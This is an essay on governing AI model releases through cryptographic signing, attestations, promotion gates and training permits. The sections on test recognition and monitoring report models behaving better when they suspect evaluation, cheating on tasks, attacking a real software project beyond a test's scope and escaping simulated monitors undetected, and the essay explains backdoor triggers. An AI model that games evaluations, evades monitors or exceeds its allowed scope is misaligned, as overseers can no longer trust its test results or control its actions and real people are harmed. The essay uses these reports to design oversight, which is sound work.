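If a release needed a board committee's signature, the signature would have to refer to an exact version of the model, because a developer saves many versions during training. Signing tools can tie an approval to particular files, and anyone can later check that the files haven't changed. The signature doesn't prove that the model in those files is safe, which is much harder to establish.

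### Signing one release

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. A developer could combine it with other tools to sign a release in five steps:

1. Software hashes each file of weights. It also hashes the other files the model needs, such as its settings and its tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes.

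2. The software lists the files in a manifest. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, each entry pairs a file's path with its hash:

```
weights-1     4be1...
weights-2     a07c...
settings      19d3...
tokenizer     e86f...
```

3. Staff add attestations, which are signed statements that someone carried out a stated process on a stated object. One might list the hashes of the training data, another the version of the training code, and a third the tests and their results. Each includes the hash of the model it describes, so nobody can attach a good test report to a different model.

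4. The developer signs the whole manifest, so that removing or replacing any file makes the signature invalid. Each approver then signs the manifest's hash together with a decision, such as "internal use until 1 March".

5. Before loading the model, the computer that will run it hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signatures.

The OpenSSF format covers the manifest and the developer's signature, which tells users who published the model. Approvers need to sign separately to record their consent. Signers can use ordinary key pairs, certificates, or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to the signer's online account and records it in a public log. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

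For the last step, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate", software that allows, quarantines or blocks a model before it enters a trusted system. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the file then tries to contact an outside server during a test in an isolated environment, the gate blocks the model.

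Tan and colleagues designed the gate mainly for models from outside, but a developer could use it for its own releases and make the panel's signatures one of the conditions. Their position paper has no results yet, but they plan to measure how long the gate takes and how often it stops harmless models.

### Who writes the record

An attestation is only as reliable as the process that produced it. A developer that writes its own record could list a clean dataset but train on a different one, and every signature would still be valid.

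In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this at Ghent University. Their platform trains the model itself. Users upload data, a model and settings, but cannot run their own code there. The platform hashes all inputs and outputs and signs the record with its own key. In tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the recorded files.

Making the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training job lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were tiny jobs on a single consumer graphics card, and a frontier run would have far more data to hash. Even so, making the record would probably add very little time to a run that lasts for weeks.

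A bigger drawback is that the platform accepts only a few pre-approved kinds of job, while frontier developers constantly change their training code. It also signs every record with the same key, so anyone who stole that key could forge any record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping the key in a hardware security module (HSM). The platform doesn't check whether the data are biased or malicious, so a poisoned dataset in the right format still gets an accurate hash.

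Hashing a large model also takes time. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) needed up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion weights (about 8.6 gigabytes) on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes. Their best method on a graphics processor was 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and the hash function. Signing took about 9 milliseconds.

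Fifty minutes hardly matters for a release that took months to prepare, but it could matter if the developer checks the model every time a computer loads it. Insider sabotage is a good reason to check that often. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who sabotaged its models. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that an attacker could also change the model while it moves from the processor that checked it to the one that runs it. Hashing the weights where they will run reduces that risk.

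### A name and a forecast

A certificate ties a key to a name, a link the CA can check before it signs. An approved release implies that the model will behave acceptably, even with users and tasks the approvers did not anticipate. Matching hashes show that two copies of a model are identical, but not whether the model is dangerous. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. For example, a model might write secure programs unless the request mentions a certain company. The files would match the manifest, the signatures would be valid, and the model would pass any test that didn't mention the company.

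Approvers could turn much of a release decision into statements that someone can check. "Team A ran these 40 tests on these files on 3 December, and the model failed two" is a claim about the past, like a certificate, while "The two failures are acceptable" is a judgement. If the signed file records claims and judgements separately, investigators can later tell whether the testers reported falsely or the approvers judged badly.

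### When a model recognises a test

An accurate test report can mislead approvers if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in a pre-release test that in 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

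Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. The safe model is then 9.5 times as likely to pass. But if the dangerous model recognises the test half the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 55% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.7. A pass is then almost useless as evidence of safety, and five approvers who rely on it will all be misled in the same way.

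The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved this way, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more relevant measurement. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in its automated audits and scored how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was high enough to connect that awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been without it, or by how much.

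The evidence on that question is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they often cheated. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

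In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. True and false descriptions of what the test measured shifted the results in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

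A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Approvers would learn most from comparing tests with real use, but before a release the only real use is the developer's own. That is a reason to let staff use a model for some time before customers do. Other developers will need this comparison too. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

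Bad results deserve more weight than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model that had attacked a real software project during an AISI security test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is simulated. An approver should therefore be wary of a colleague who dismisses a failed test because the model "knew it wasn't real".

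Many developers also rely on monitoring to catch what the tests missed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they expected. In the least protected of AISI's simulated environments, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

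According to 凤凰网, the 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model's safeguards were off, and the monitor saw only its actions, not its reasoning. An attestation that gave only the 45%, or only the 16%, would be accurate but would mislead approvers. It should also include the set-up and the number of refusals.

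### Changes after approval

Approvers sign off on a model in a particular state and setting, and staff may change either one the next day. A gate that compares hashes of the weights will detect changes to the weights but not other changes.

| Change | Effect on the weights' hash | Why the old approval may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | New hash | The model may lose its habit of refusing dangerous requests |
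| Compression, by rounding or removing weights | New hash | Behaviour may shift in ways that nobody has tested |
| An adapter (a small set of extra weights added when the model loads) | None | It can have much the same effect as fine-tuning |
| New system instructions (standing orders that come before each user's request) | None | The same model may pursue different aims |
| New tools, such as internet access | None | The model can act where before it could only write |
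| More computation at use | None | The model can reason for longer or make more attempts |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows how much a model's effects depend on its setting. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The same weights could not have affected them without internet access.

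The same figures illustrate the effect of more computation. Nine in 43 is about 21%, so if an operator ran the task ten times under those conditions and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such action would be about 90%. Approvers who relied on tests of single attempts would learn little about the risk from a service that makes thousands of attempts.

Approval should therefore cover the setting in which a model runs as well as its weights. The OpenSSF format can list configuration files in the same manifest. The gate that Tan and colleagues propose also reads a statement of the permissions a model needs, such as network access. A developer could add the system instructions, adapters, safety filters and a limit on computation per request. Spoczynski and Melara warn that when models, adapters and instructions are combined at the moment of use, current systems cannot attest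 to the combination while still checking each part efficiently, so covering such combinations would take new engineering.

If the panel had to vote on every changed file, it would soon stop reading them. Spoczynski and Melara say a typical company may need to check dozens of model variants a day. The approval could instead set limits within which staff may make changes without another vote. For example, staff might be allowed to reword the instructions on tone, and to compress the model with a named program if the compressed model passes the original tests again. Giving the model internet access, weakening a filter or fine-tuning on new data would still need the panel's approval.

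Hashes can help enforce such limits. Gan and Ghodsi's software can hash each layer of a model separately, so that an auditor can see which layers fine-tuning has changed. If staff had permission to retrain only the last two layers, a change to an earlier layer would be obvious. But the hashes wouldn't show how much the model's behaviour had changed, since a small edit can have a large effect.

### Revoking a certificate and recalling a model

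Browsers check for revoked certificates because their users want protection from impostors. Someone who has downloaded a model to write malware has no similar reason to check and will ignore a notice withdrawing the model's approval.

Withdrawing a signature would still help people whom the model itself might harm. Suppose a developer discovers a backdoor in weights that it published last year. It could publish a notice with the manifest's hash, and companies whose gates look for such notices would stop loading the model. Like a browser's user, these companies would want to know about the withdrawal. A fine-tuned copy would have a different hash, however, so a company could not match it to the notice unless it had kept a record of the original. Layer hashes could identify a copy in which some layers were unchanged, but a user who wanted to hide the copy's origin could slightly alter every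 layer.

Since a developer can switch off an interface but not a downloaded copy, the decision to publish weights deserves the highest threshold.

### What a training permit could name

A training run has no finished weights to hash when approvers decide whether to start it. They could instead sign a permit that describes the run. Tan and colleagues list what a record of training should contain: the data, the code, the software environment, the main settings, the hardware, and details of the run such as its dates and results. They mean it as a record of how someone made a model, but everything except the end date, the logs and the results can be fixed in advance. A permit might look like this:

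| Item | What the permit says |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The hash of the weights from which training begins |
| Code | The hashes of the training program and its settings |
| Data | The hashes of the datasets, practice tasks and grading programs |
| Surroundings | The approved software, monitoring and network access |
| Computation | At most 10²⁵ operations |
| Expiry | 60 days after signing |
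| Checkpoints | New consent after each quarter of the computation |

Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they would use up 10²⁵ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and would reach a checkpoint about once a week. The cap prevents staff from quietly extending a run that is going well. The permit also names the code, because a better training method could produce a more capable model without exceeding the cap. The starting point matters because a developer could otherwise split one large run into several small ones, each below the cap.

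In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks. Nobody can hash those attempts beforehand, but the permit can specify the tasks and the program that scores them. A small change to the scoring can reward different behaviour, so it should not count as routine maintenance.

At each checkpoint, software would hash the saved weights, and the approvers would review new test results and any alarms before consenting to the next stretch of training. Their consent would include that hash, so training could continue only from the weights they had reviewed. The last hash would go into the release manifest. Anyone with access to the records could then trace a released model back to the permit for its training.

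Such a record has to be made during the run. Spoczynski and Melara note that random steps and differences between machines make it hard to repeat a training run exactly, so an auditor who retrained the model would probably get different weights even if the developer was honest.

If each chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle while waiting for consent wastes $480,000 a day, which would put pressure on the approvers. The developer could let training continue for one more stretch while the approvers review the last checkpoint, and stop it if they haven't consented by the end of the stretch. In the example, this would allow up to a week of training that nobody had approved. For a model close to a dangerous threshold, the stretches should be shorter or the run should wait for consent.

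The permit also needs a way to handle repairs. Engineers often fix faults during a run, and every fix changes the code's hash. One reviewer could approve a fix that doesn't change the data, scoring, network access or monitoring, and the full panel could decide on anything else. Engineers in a hurry may describe too many changes as minor, so the panel should see the whole list of changes at the next checkpoint.

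The software that starts large jobs would have to check the permit and refuse any job that doesn't match it.

### After a bad decision

Approvers can sign a sensible-looking permit for a dangerous run, and their signatures will still be valid. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, accepts this limitation in his own design, which is for an AI agent that has stopped because of a fault and is not allowed to decide for itself whether to resume. He calls the design "an accountability mechanism, not an access-control mechanism".

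The system assembles the evidence, including the time, the cause of the halt and a hash of the agent's activity log. A named person then adds a decision, its reason and its scope, and signs both the evidence and the decision. The system cannot forge that person's consent without their private key, and if the person later changes the evidence, the signature becomes invalid. A threshold version requires several people to sign the same evidence and decision, and counts each person once. In simulations that required two signers, the software rejected all 2,000 attempts made with only one key. These simulations confirm that the software counts signers correctly, but they did not test how well people decide.

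The same design would also work for a release or a checkpoint. Suppose a model causes serious harm in March, and an executive says nobody warned the panel in January. If the signed file contains a failed test, investigators can see that the warning was there and what reason each approver gave for going ahead. If it contains only good results, the approvers have a defense, and investigators can turn to whoever prepared the file. The signature also makes it much harder for approvers to claim they never received the file.

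Such a record may also influence the decision. Suppose an approver knows that a model is dangerous but would gain $400,000 on shares from its release, and would lose $1 million if blamed for the resulting harm. If poor records leave only a 30% chance of blame, the expected loss is $300,000, so the approver still profits from approving. If a signed record raises the chance to 80%, the expected loss is $800,000, which is more than the gain. The record deters such approvals only if someone outside the panel can open the file and impose a penalty. It may also make nervous approvers refuse good requests, so they should have to sign their reasons for refusing as well.

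Stolen keys are an exception to all this. Fernandez's design doesn't cover them, and an approver who regrets a decision could claim that a thief signed it. A device that signs only when its owner touches it would make that claim less believable. After an approver is removed, Fernandez's software rejects any new signatures from that person. Their earlier approvals and refusals stay valid, with a note that they have since lost the role.
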